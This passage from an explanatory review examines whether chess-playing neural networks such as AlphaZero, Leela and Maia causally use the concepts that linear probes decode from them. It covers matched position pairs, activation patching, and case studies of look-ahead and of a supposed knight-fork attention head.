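# Causal tests of whether chess networks use the concepts that probes find in them

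## Chess networks, concept probes, and what it means to use a concept

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position as input and outputs predictions about it, usually a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights come from training on a very large number of positions rather than from hand-written chess strategy. For each position, it computes thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers, called activations. Since 2021, researchers have shown that a simple model called a probe can often use these activations to predict human chess concepts, such as whether a knight is pinned or a king is unsafe. A concept here is any property of a position that a rule or a program can compute.

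A successful probe does not show whether the network's later layers use the concept. To find out, an experimenter has to change the concept inside the network and measure the effect on the evaluation or the chosen move.

### From board to move

Most of the networks in this literature descend from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network. The input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8, with one cell per square. Twelve grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. The rest hold the seven preceding positions, castling rights and some counters. Twenty blocks of layers then process the stack one after another. Each block computes something from its input and adds the result to that input, so information can pass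 through many blocks largely unchanged. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 in total.

The last block's output goes to two output layers, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. The value head predicts the result of the game, as one number between −1 and 1 in AlphaZero and as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in many newer networks.

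In actual play, a tree search runs on top of the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this search in Leela Chess Zero, the open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The search explores lines of play from the current position, guided at first by the policy head's move probabilities, and the value head scores each position it reaches. Moves with high probabilities or good scores get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited move. In training, the policy head learns to match these visit counts, while the value head learns to predict the final result. Training therefore pushes the policy head towards moves that look good only after some calculation.

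Researchers studying concepts generally switch off the search and examine a single pass through the network, because that pass produces the activations. The network is still a strong player without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) put the Lichess rating of Leela's policy network alone above 2600.

### Which networks researchers have studied

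Leela's recent networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each input token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. In Leela, each of the 64 squares is a token. Jenner and colleagues point out that the final score of a move depends only on the vectors at the move's starting and ending squares. This structure makes Leela convenient for causal work, since an experimenter can alter the vector at one square and leave the other 63 alone.

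The networks differ in their input and in what their makers trained them to predict:

- **AlphaZero** is the convolutional network just described. DeepMind did not share its weights, which is presumably one reason why outside groups have turned to Leela.
- **Leela T82**, the network of both Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues, has 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and about 109 million parameters.
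- **Leela BT4** also has 15 layers but 1,024 numbers per square. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that without search it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.
- **The searchless transformer** of Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, has up to 270 million parameters. It learned to predict the scores that Stockfish 16, a conventional engine, gives to each legal move.
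- **Maia-2** predicts the move a human would play, mistakes included, given the ratings of both players. Its tokens are channels of a convolutional encoder and do not correspond to squares.
- **Maia-3** does the same job with squares as tokens. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that it matches the human move 57.1% of the time, against 52.0% for Maia-2.
- **Move-sequence language models**, such as Allie, take the list of moves played so far and never receive the board itself. Any representation of where the pieces stand is one that the model has built.
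- **Stockfish's evaluation network** is small and fast and outputs only an evaluation. It has no policy head; a conventional tree search picks the move.

### Reading concepts with probes

The study by McGrath and colleagues, published in a shorter journal version as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), set the pattern for chess. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any human concept in its activations had to arise from self-play.

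They defined a concept as a function from the position to a number. For example, "the player to move has both bishops" is a function that returns 1 or 0. For richer concepts, they used the terms in the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8. Its programmers wrote that function by hand as a sum of terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and other things chess players talk about. They also added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and contested files.

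The procedure takes positions from human games, runs each through the network, and records the activations after a given block along with the true value of the concept. A linear probe then predicts the concept as a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant:

predicted concept = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of 16,384 activations and *w* the list of weights. For yes-or-no concepts the sum passes through a logistic function. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero. With at most 100,000 training positions for 16,384 weights, an unpenalised probe could easily overfit. The penalty also keeps the probe simple, so it can do little chess analysis itself. The test score comes from another 30,000 positions. For graded concepts it is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that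 always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts it is accuracy, rescaled so that coin-flipping scores 0.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw input to see how much the network's computation had added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts, to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary targets. The journal version also includes the untrained network as a baseline.

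The probes found many of the concepts. The probe for Stockfish 8's total evaluation scored very low early in training, but after 64,000 training steps it reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth block on. A good number of other concepts also became decodable at around 32,000 steps. However, several concepts about pawns stayed hard to predict throughout, and Stockfish's material term became less predictable from the later blocks as training went on.

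The 2021 version also has an analysis labeled "use of concepts", which predicts the value head's output from a weighted sum of concept values and tracks the weights over training. Material gains weight first, and king safety and mobility later. This is informative about the network's style, but it relates the board to the output without examining the activations. A concept gets a large weight whenever it correlates with good evaluations, whatever the network computes internally. McGrath and colleagues were clear that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

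Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with behavioural tests in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained probes for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the "bridge", two pieces that the opponent cannot disconnect. As a control, they shuffled the cells of each board in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They then tested an AlphaZero-style agent on each pattern. For the helpful patterns, the test was a board on which the agent wins if it exploits the pattern and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could win with all of these patterns. It did worse on patterns that mark cells as pointless to fill, and still played in such cells in about 25% of the tests. The probes for those patterns were also weaker.

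That agreement is suggestive, but neither method tests whether the activations affect the move. The probe relates the board to the activations, and the behavioural test relates the board to the move. Lovering and colleagues wrote, "we do not run a counterfactual study", and noted that an agent might pass every test by following a cruder rule, such as blocking any chain that is about to win.

### Why a probe can succeed on an unused concept

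Chess makes this problem worse than it is in many other domains, because every concept on the list follows from the board. The input already contains all the information, and layers can only lose it or make it easier to extract. A high score at block 10 therefore shows that the concept is easy to extract there, and the comparison with the raw input shows that the network made it easier. Neither result shows that any later part of the network extracts it. A probe that is too flexible can also score well by exploiting noise, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

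The concept may also correlate with something else that the network does use. A pinned knight, for example, is by definition on a line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen. If a network represented attacks along lines but not pins, a pin probe would still beat chance, even on new positions, because the correlation holds there too. Testing on held-out data therefore can't rule out this problem, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They found a hint of it in the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 positions the probe was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The probe had evidently learned something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

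The concept may instead be a by-product. A network that works out where each bishop can move has nearly worked out whether a bishop is hemmed in, whether or not that matters to its output. Such by-products also turn up in other networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the final layer of image models that count objects, the count was easy to decode from the patches showing the objects, but those patches no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the patches did influence the answer, but the count was hard to decode from them.

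Maia-2 provides the clearest chess example of behaviour changing while the decodability of concepts stays nearly constant. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected positions where the network blunders when given low player ratings but finds the best move when given high ones. It then probed for 172 concepts. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only 0.57 percentage points (one standard deviation) across rating levels. The share of best moves, however, rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999. Differences in how well a probe can read these concepts therefore do not explain the difference between weak and strong play.

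There is an opposite trap, and it matters for reading null results. A network can use a quantity while the probe for it points in a useless direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight that a linear probe assigns is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance of the activations along that direction, n the number of examples and λ the strength of a penalty on squared weights. With λ = 0, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a trace of accidental covariance. They tried this on people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, which earlier work had shown to be editable. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, but moving activations along its direction did no better than leaving the model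 alone (an error of 13.7 either way). A penalised probe cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for the purpose. McGrath and colleagues did penalise their probes, though with a different penalty, and they set its strength by predictive accuracy. Whether those directions would work for editing is an open question.

### What "used" means

The definition needs two positions. Call the first x, and let x′ differ from it in the concept and in as little else as possible. Let y be the output of interest, either the value or the log-odds of a particular move, log(p/(1−p)) for a move with probability p. Changing the board changes the output by

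Δ(board) = y(x′) − y(x)

Now keep the board as it is. Run the network on x as far as layer l, edit the activations there so that they represent the concept as it stands in x′, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output is now ỹ, the edit has changed it by

Δ(edit) = ỹ − y(x)

The network *uses* the concept at layer l if, averaged over many such pairs, Δ(edit) has the same sign as Δ(board) and about the same size. Comparing them pair by pair is also useful, because the effects of a concept that helps in some positions and hurts in others can cancel in the average.

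*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) has an example that gives a sense of how large an effect to expect. In one position, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. The network gives that push a probability of 37% and puts Black's chances at 40.3% to win and 5.6% to lose. When White's pawn is removed from b2, the rook can no longer be trapped, and the probability of the push drops to 4.76%. Black's chances become 17.1% to win and 5.2% to lose. The move's log-odds have fallen by about 2.5, and Black's chance of winning minus its chance of losing has fallen by about 23 percentage points. An edit that erased "the rook can be trapped" from the activations, with the pawn still on b2, should have effects of about that size. If the probability of the push only slips from 37% to 36%, the edit has missed whatever the network uses. If the probability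 rises, the edit has affected something other than this concept.

The example also shows why the comparison is hard. Removing the pawn wins material for Black, which should raise Black's chances, so erasing only the trap should lower them by more than 23 points. McGrath and colleagues had the same difficulty with a queen pinned to its king, because no change on the board can move the queen out of danger without exposing the king to check. They suggested editing the network's activations instead but did not try it, and they warned that it might push the network into states it never reaches in normal operation, with incoherent results.

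Emneby and colleagues use a closely related definition, intervention faithfulness, which requires the output after an edit to match what a known formula gives for the new value. Chess has no formula for how much a pinned knight worsens a position, so the test has to use the network's own response to a changed board instead. A network that badly undervalues pins can therefore still use the concept of a pin, provided the edit moves its output by the same too-small amount as changing the board does.

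The layer also matters, so one null result at one layer is weak evidence that a network does not use a concept. McGrath and colleagues could decode Stockfish's imbalance term, which scores unequal combinations of pieces, from early blocks but not from the last one. A network could use a concept like that in an intermediate calculation and no longer represent it by the last block, in which case an edit near the output would have no effect.

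Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the concept can be decoded, which a probe with proper baselines can answer. The second is whether editing the concept changes anything. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with one early test of this, which removes the probe's directions from a language model's activations and checks whether performance changes. The third is whether the edit changes the right thing, which requires predicting beforehand which way the output should move and how far.

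The gap between the first two can be large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

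The gap between the second and the third gets less attention, and much published evidence supports only the second. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance to a network's activations will change its moves, so experiments that edit activations need random and placebo directions for comparison. Even a more drastic intervention, such as retraining a network without a concept, needs a prediction of what should change. If an experimenter writes "White's king is unsafe" into the activations and White's evaluation goes up, the edit has changed the network's output, but the result counts against the claim that the network uses king safety in that form.

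## Pairs of legal positions that differ in one concept

The definition of use compares a change on the board with a change in the activations, and both come from a pair of positions. The pair sets the size and direction of the effect that an edit to the activations has to reproduce. It usually supplies the edit too, because experimenters copy activations from one position into the run on the other, or average the difference between the two over many pairs. Any other difference between the two boards therefore affects both sides of the comparison, so the two changes can agree closely even if the experiment is testing the wrong concept.

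### Legal and plausible boards

A chess network returns an output for any arrangement of pieces, including one with three white kings. Training did not optimize its outputs for such boards, so they are weak evidence about what it does in a normal game.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move and tested it on boards unlike any in its training data. On ordinary positions, all of its moves were legal and 56.3% matched Stockfish's first choice. On artificial boards with two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched. Part of that drop is because the artificial boards offer many more moves to choose from. But Stockfish's top ten contained the network's move only 13.8% of the time,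 against 94.2% on ordinary positions. The network still played mostly legal moves but was much worse at choosing good ones, so the effect of a pin on such boards may be a poor guide to its effect in normal play.

Legal positions can be unlike those in ordinary games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes boards with randomly placed pieces, where the only constraint was that the side not to move could not be in check. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of them, against 0.4% of ordinary positions. Positions with a check accounted for 57–97% of the illegal moves that the tested language models made on the random boards. A study of pins that used boards like these would therefore have a check in about half of its positions.

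Edited boards also have no real game history, but Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input. Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current board, and inventing a history. The choice usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They eventually fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without a history, which did not reduce its playing strength.

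### Separating a pin from an alignment

A piece is pinned to its king when moving it would expose the king to attack. In position A below, Black has a king on e8, a pawn on b7 and a knight on c6. White has a bishop on b5 and a king on g1. It is Black's move. The bishop attacks the knight, and the king is behind the knight on the same diagonal, so the knight has no legal moves.

The other boards differ in the king's square, the pawn's square or both. Each string describes a board from the eighth rank down to the first, with digits for runs of empty squares and capital letters for White's pieces.

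| Position | Board | Bishop and king on one diagonal | Knight pinned | Legal moves for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4k3/1p6/2n5/1B6/8/8/8/6K1 | yes | yes | 6 |
| B (pawn on d7) | 4k3/3p4/2n5/1B6/8/8/8/6K1 | yes | no | 14 |
| C (king on f8) | 5k2/1p6/2n5/1B6/8/8/8/6K1 | no | no | 14 |
| D (both changes) | 5k2/3p4/2n5/1B6/8/8/8/6K1 | no | no | 15 |

Moving the king aside removes the pin and turns A into C, but it also takes the king off the bishop's diagonal. A network that detected only an enemy bishop on its king's diagonal, regardless of what stood in between, would respond to this change in the same way as a network that detected pins. This is a real concern because *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that, in the searchless transformer, editing a placebo direction for this kind of alignment had a larger effect than editing the pin direction.

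Comparing A with B separates the pin from the diagonal that the bishop and king share. The pawn on d7 is a second piece between them, so the king stays safe if the knight moves. This removes the pin, but the bishop and king are still on the same diagonal. In all of these positions the bishop attacks the knight and a pawn defends it, because a pawn on either b7 or d7 guards c6. Otherwise the pair would also differ in whether the knight is defended.

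The pawn structure still differs. In B, Black has a central pawn instead of one near the edge, it can advance two squares instead of one, and it occupies a square that the king could otherwise use. Any of this might shift the evaluation. Position D helps here. With *y* as the output,

effect of the pin = [y(A) − y(C)] − [y(B) − y(D)]

Both brackets contain the king's step from f8 to e8 and the alignment, but only the first contains the pin. The pawn stays on the same square within each bracket, so its own contribution cancels. This works only to the extent that the effects are additive, and they are not exactly additive even on a nearly empty board, because a king protects a pawn on d7 from e8 but not from f8.

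The choice of output also matters, because Leela masks illegal moves. Jenner and colleagues describe how its policy head gives every move a raw score, or logit, then sets the scores of illegal moves to minus infinity before turning the scores into probabilities. Going from B to A therefore sets the probability of every knight move to zero, even if the network has computed nothing about pins. The remaining moves gain the probability the knight moves had, so their log-odds rise. The mask does not affect the value output, the raw scores before masking, or the ratio between the probabilities of two moves that are legal on both boards, such as Ke7 and Kf7.

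The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues has no such mask, so it has to learn about pins to play legally. In 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, it chose only four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, out of 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board. This is good behavioural evidence that the transformer tracks pins, but it doesn't show where in the network this happens.

These four boards would be a poor choice for an actual experiment, because White has no realistic way to win any of them and the pin may barely affect the evaluation. The same two changes would work better in positions from real games with more pieces on the board, where a pinned knight can lead to the loss of material.

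### Building pairs in quantity

The quickest method is to edit existing positions with a program. Jenner and colleagues used three kinds of edit: adding a pawn of either colour, removing a pawn, and moving any other piece to an empty square. After discarding illegal results, they typically had a few hundred candidates per position and used a weaker network to help choose among them. They wanted to spoil the best move subtly, for whatever reason, so their pairs do not isolate a named concept. To isolate one, a program would have to compute a list of concepts on both boards (material, checks, attacked and defended pieces, alignments) and keep the pairs in which only the intended concept changes.

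Sometimes the edit also has to preserve particular moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used puzzles where Leela splits its probability about evenly between two winning lines, along with altered boards compatible with both lines.

Even a tiny edit can change the chosen move for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), shifting one king or pawn in 25 puzzles changed a language model's move in 96% of the variants. A changed move alone is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses the concept. The pair needs comparison edits of similar size that leave the concept unchanged, such as moving White's king from g1 to h1 in position A.

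A king cannot be deleted to remove a check, because every legal position has both kings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies moves that fork the enemy king and queen, meaning that they attack both at once. To remove the check but keep the attack on the queen, Litman's program moves the enemy king to the nearest square where the forking piece no longer attacks it, provided that the position stays legal and the opponent cannot capture the forking piece. The original position and the versions without the check, without the attack on the queen, and without either make four boards, much like the four for the pin.

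The same work also uses a simpler comparison that keeps the board fixed and changes only the move. It compares the fork with the network's highest-ranked quiet move in that position, where a quiet move captures nothing, gives no check, creates no new attack and does not lose the moving piece. But the two moves generally involve different squares and often different pieces, so the method suits concepts about moves better than concepts about positions.

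Instead of editing positions, researchers can search a large database of games for positions with and without the concept, matched on everything else that seems important. These positions come from real games, so they are plausible and have a real move history. However, no two of them differ in only one respect, so researchers have to compare the averages of the two classes, and any feature they did not match could explain a difference between those averages.

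### Chess960 as a test of unfamiliar positions

Chess960 offers positions that are legal and sensible but unfamiliar. It shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game, in the same order for both sides, and keeps almost all the other rules. Memorised openings are of little use, but pins and open files work as usual. Researchers can therefore use Chess960 to check whether a probe or an edit derived from ordinary positions captures the concept itself or the formations that usually come with it. The positions don't isolate a concept, because so much of the board changes at once.

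Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues ran this check on probes for the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Experts rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on each wing. Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on positions from a standard test suite, then applied them to the Chess960 positions. With the best kind of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

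The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, which is more than the paper's table supports. Across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, the drops range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Accuracy also fell with depth, from roughly 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts. The data also fit a milder reading, that the probes learned familiar formations on which the network did not depend. Probes trained on Chess960 alone could in principle settle this. Logistic probes trained this way did worse on all six concepts than probes carried over from standard chess, but they had only 240 positions to learn from, with 1,024 activations for each, so their poor results are weak evidence about the network. The study did not edit any activations, so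 it leaves open whether the network uses the concepts in either kind of chess.

How well such a network plays Chess960 also depends on the opponent. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues chose a legal move in 96.45% of Chess960 starting positions. Its Lichess ratings were nearly the same in the two games, 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues guess that this is because humans also rely on remembered openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This makes Chess960 a reasonable second set of positions for causal tests, provided that the experimenter measures the effect of changing the board separately for Chess960, since the network may respond differently to a pin in unfamiliar positions.

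### The knight-fork head in Maia-3

The best illustration of why matching matters is a series of LessWrong forum posts by Litman that ended in August 2026. Litman wanted to find where the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, recognises a knight fork of king and queen. The network was set to imitate highly skilled players.

The first post, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, describes a program that collected such forks from Lichess games. The forking move could not be a capture, and the opponent could not capture the knight in reply. Litman then computed the forking move's logit at successive layers, treating each intermediate state as the network's final one. Across 500 forks, the logit tended to jump at layer 5, counting from zero.

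One attention head in that layer, head 5, looked very much like a fork detector. An attention head (unrelated to the policy and value heads) is a part of a transformer layer that moves information between squares. Head 5 connected squares a knight's move apart. Ablating it, or removing its contribution to the residual stream, lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.78 over 100 forks. If the scores of the other moves stay the same, a drop of 2.78 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 6%. Ablating any other head in the layer changed the fork's logit by no more than 0.14.

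Matched edits had already complicated the picture. Litman, in *Fork around and find out part 2*, deleted the queen from the fork positions, which left only a check, or moved the king, which left only an attack on the queen. The logit made its jump at layer 5 in 92% of the real forks, about 70% of the plain checks, 32% of the plain queen attacks and 6% of the moves that did neither. Litman also computed the same kind of difference of differences as in the pin example:

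I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

This stayed near zero through most of the network and reached only about 1.5 logits at the end. So at layer 5 the fork's score was roughly the sum of the scores for a check and an attack on a queen, with no sign of anything extra for the fork. The series' running example was flawed because the forking move was also checkmate, and it still won after the queen was deleted.

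These edits varied the check and the attack on the queen, but every board in the set still had a knight making the move. They could not reveal whether the head responded to forks or to knights. The final post compared the head's effect on other classes of move, and the fork reading fell apart:

| Class of move | Change in logit after ablating the head |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
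| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Empty knight attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Empty knight attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Empty knight attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Empty knight attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Good knight move that attacks something | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that attacks something | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

Each number is a move's logit without the head minus its logit with the head. The number is negative if the head normally raises the move's logit and positive if the head normally lowers it.

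The pawn fork row is decisive because a pawn fork is the same tactic with a different piece, and the head hardly affects it. The head also suppresses many knight moves, especially quiet ones that achieve nothing. Litman's revised description of the head is a "knight move auditor", which favours knight moves that make real threats and suppresses pointless ones. On this reading, the knight fork of king and queen is just the most extreme case of a good knight threat.

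The evidence against a fork detector is strong, but the new description is less well supported. Litman counted a move as good if it was the network's first choice, and as bad if it ranked tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2%. Any head that substantially influences knight moves will tend to have raised the top-ranked ones and lowered the bottom-ranked ones, so some of the contrast between good and bad moves follows from the selection. This problem affects the contrast between quiet and attacking moves less. It is also debatable whether the attacks on queens are "empty", because a knight is worth less than a queen and normally threatens to win material even if the queen is defended. The post describes the head as mainly suppressing pointless moves, but its effect on forks is more than three times as large as its effect on those moves.

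The result also doesn't carry over directly to larger versions of Maia-3. In the 23-million-parameter version, Litman ablated each of the 128 attention heads and found a different head in layer 5 with a knight-shaped pattern. That head and one in layer 7 together account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at the highest rating tested. A head in layer 2 contributes 0.5 to 0.75 logits to forks by each of pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. This is closer to what a general fork detector would do, but Litman suspects that the head only locates valuable pieces that a fork could hit.

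## Activation patching: locating the squares and layers that matter

Comparing a network's outputs on two matched positions shows how much a change on the board affects the output. Activation patching uses the same pair to find where in the network that effect arises. The experimenter copies a small part of the activations from the run on one position into the run on the other and measures how much the output changes. Leela has a separate vector for each square at every layer, so repeating this for each vector maps the squares and layers that matter for a decision.

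### One patch, step by step

The original position is usually called the clean position, and the slightly altered one the corrupted position. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean position and record the log-odds of the best move.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and store the vector of every square after every layer.
3. Run the clean position again, but after one layer replace the vector at one square with the stored vector for that square and layer. The other 63 squares keep their clean vectors, and the remaining layers run as usual.
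4. Record the log-odds of the same move and subtract them from the value in step 1.

Each patched run gives the log-odds reduction for one square at one layer. Mapping all 64 squares across Leela's 15 layers takes 960 patched runs per position.

Suppose the best move has a probability of 50% before the patch and 13% after it. The log-odds fall by about 1.9, from log(0.5/0.5) = 0 to log(0.13/0.87) ≈ −1.9. A reduction of this size divides the odds by about 6.7, whatever their starting value. It would lower a move's probability from 90% to about 57%, or from 5% to 0.8%.

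Patching all 64 squares at once would give the later layers exactly what they receive in the corrupted run, so the output would change as much as it does when the board changes, apart from the mask on illegal moves. That total is a natural reference for judging the effect of a single square. The single-square effects need not add up to it, because later layers combine them non-linearly.

The result also depends on the choice of corrupted position. When Jenner and colleagues patched from an unrelated puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so the test located nothing. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that in such methods, the choice of what to corrupt, substitute and measure can change the conclusion, even for a fixed model and dataset.

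### Corrupting and restoring

The four steps above put corrupted activations into a clean run. An experimenter can also run the corrupted position and restore the clean vector at one square, which tests something different.

If corrupting a square's vector lowers the best move's log-odds, the later layers depended on something in the clean vector. If restoring a square's clean vector in a corrupted run recovers the best move, that vector was sufficient, given everything else in the run.

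Corrupting a square's activations and restoring them can give different answers about whether the square matters. If two squares hold the same information and the later layers can use either, corrupting one does nothing because the other still has the clean version, but restoring either one recovers the move. If the later layers need different information from each square, corrupting either one disrupts the move, but restoring only one does nothing.

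Jenner and colleagues, whose experiments are the main application of patching to chess, patched activations from a corrupted position into the network's run on the original position. A large effect in the resulting maps is good evidence that a square matters. A small effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because another square may hold the same information.

### Future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela's network considers future moves when it picks the current one. They call this look-ahead and distinguish it from search, which would also involve comparing several lines of play.

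They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. They count each player's turn as a move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the first player's follow-up. To remove easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
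- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move was predictable in principle.

About 22,500 puzzles survived, or 2.5%. Before they added the weak network as a filter, their results were noisy and the effects often small.

The researchers chose a corrupted position for each puzzle from a few hundred small edits. They kept the edits that pushed Leela's probability for the best move below 10% but lowered that move's log-odds in the weak network by no more than 0.2. They dropped edits that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a better move elsewhere. From the remaining edits, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

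In the running example, White plays a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The corrupted board differs from the original only on h6, so it is unsurprising that patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer. In a late layer, patching g6, where the knight lands, has the largest effect. This is also expected, because the policy head computes the move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, however, patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later, has the largest effect.

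This pattern held across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55. The filters guarantee that the corrupted board lowers the best move's log-odds by at least 2.2, since its probability falls from 50% or more to under 10%. An effect of 1.88 from a single square is therefore large, although the full drop is presumably well above 2.2 in many puzzles.

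The square of the opponent's reply did not have a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

#### The attention head L12H12

If information about the third move is on h4 in the middle layers and the decision depends on g6 at the end of the network, some component must move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues looked for it by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

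An attention head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting only that weight to zero reduced the best move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together typically did much less. This is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5.

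It is also concentrated in one kind of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Where the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker, and the comparison for L12H12 reverses, with more damage from zeroing the other 4,095 weights than from zeroing the single weight.

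A second set of heads seems to compute what the third move would achieve. Of Leela's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues picked out 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. For each puzzle, they took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information flowing out of that move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. In 60% of puzzles with a line longer than three moves, this lowered the log-odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect, which rules out the explanation that any damage of this size would have hurt.

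#### A probe for the third move

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but not what its vector represents. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It scores each square *y* as a possible target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

Here *h_y* is the vector at square *y*, *h_t* is the vector at the first move's target, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A similar probe then predicts which square the piece comes from.

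The probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, so most of the accuracy depended on what Leela had learned in training.

The probing and patching results fit together well, but they don't show that the later layers use the identity of the third move. The probe shows that the move is decodable, and patching shows only that the later layers depend on something at its target square. A sharper test would rewrite the activations to represent a different third move and check whether Leela's preference for the first move shifts accordingly.

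### Longer lines and alternative lines

Diogo Cruz extended these experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using the same network and much of the same data. (Cruz gives the weak network's thresholds in the original puzzle set as 5% and 70%, not 10% and 50%, which anyone rebuilding the set would have to sort out.)

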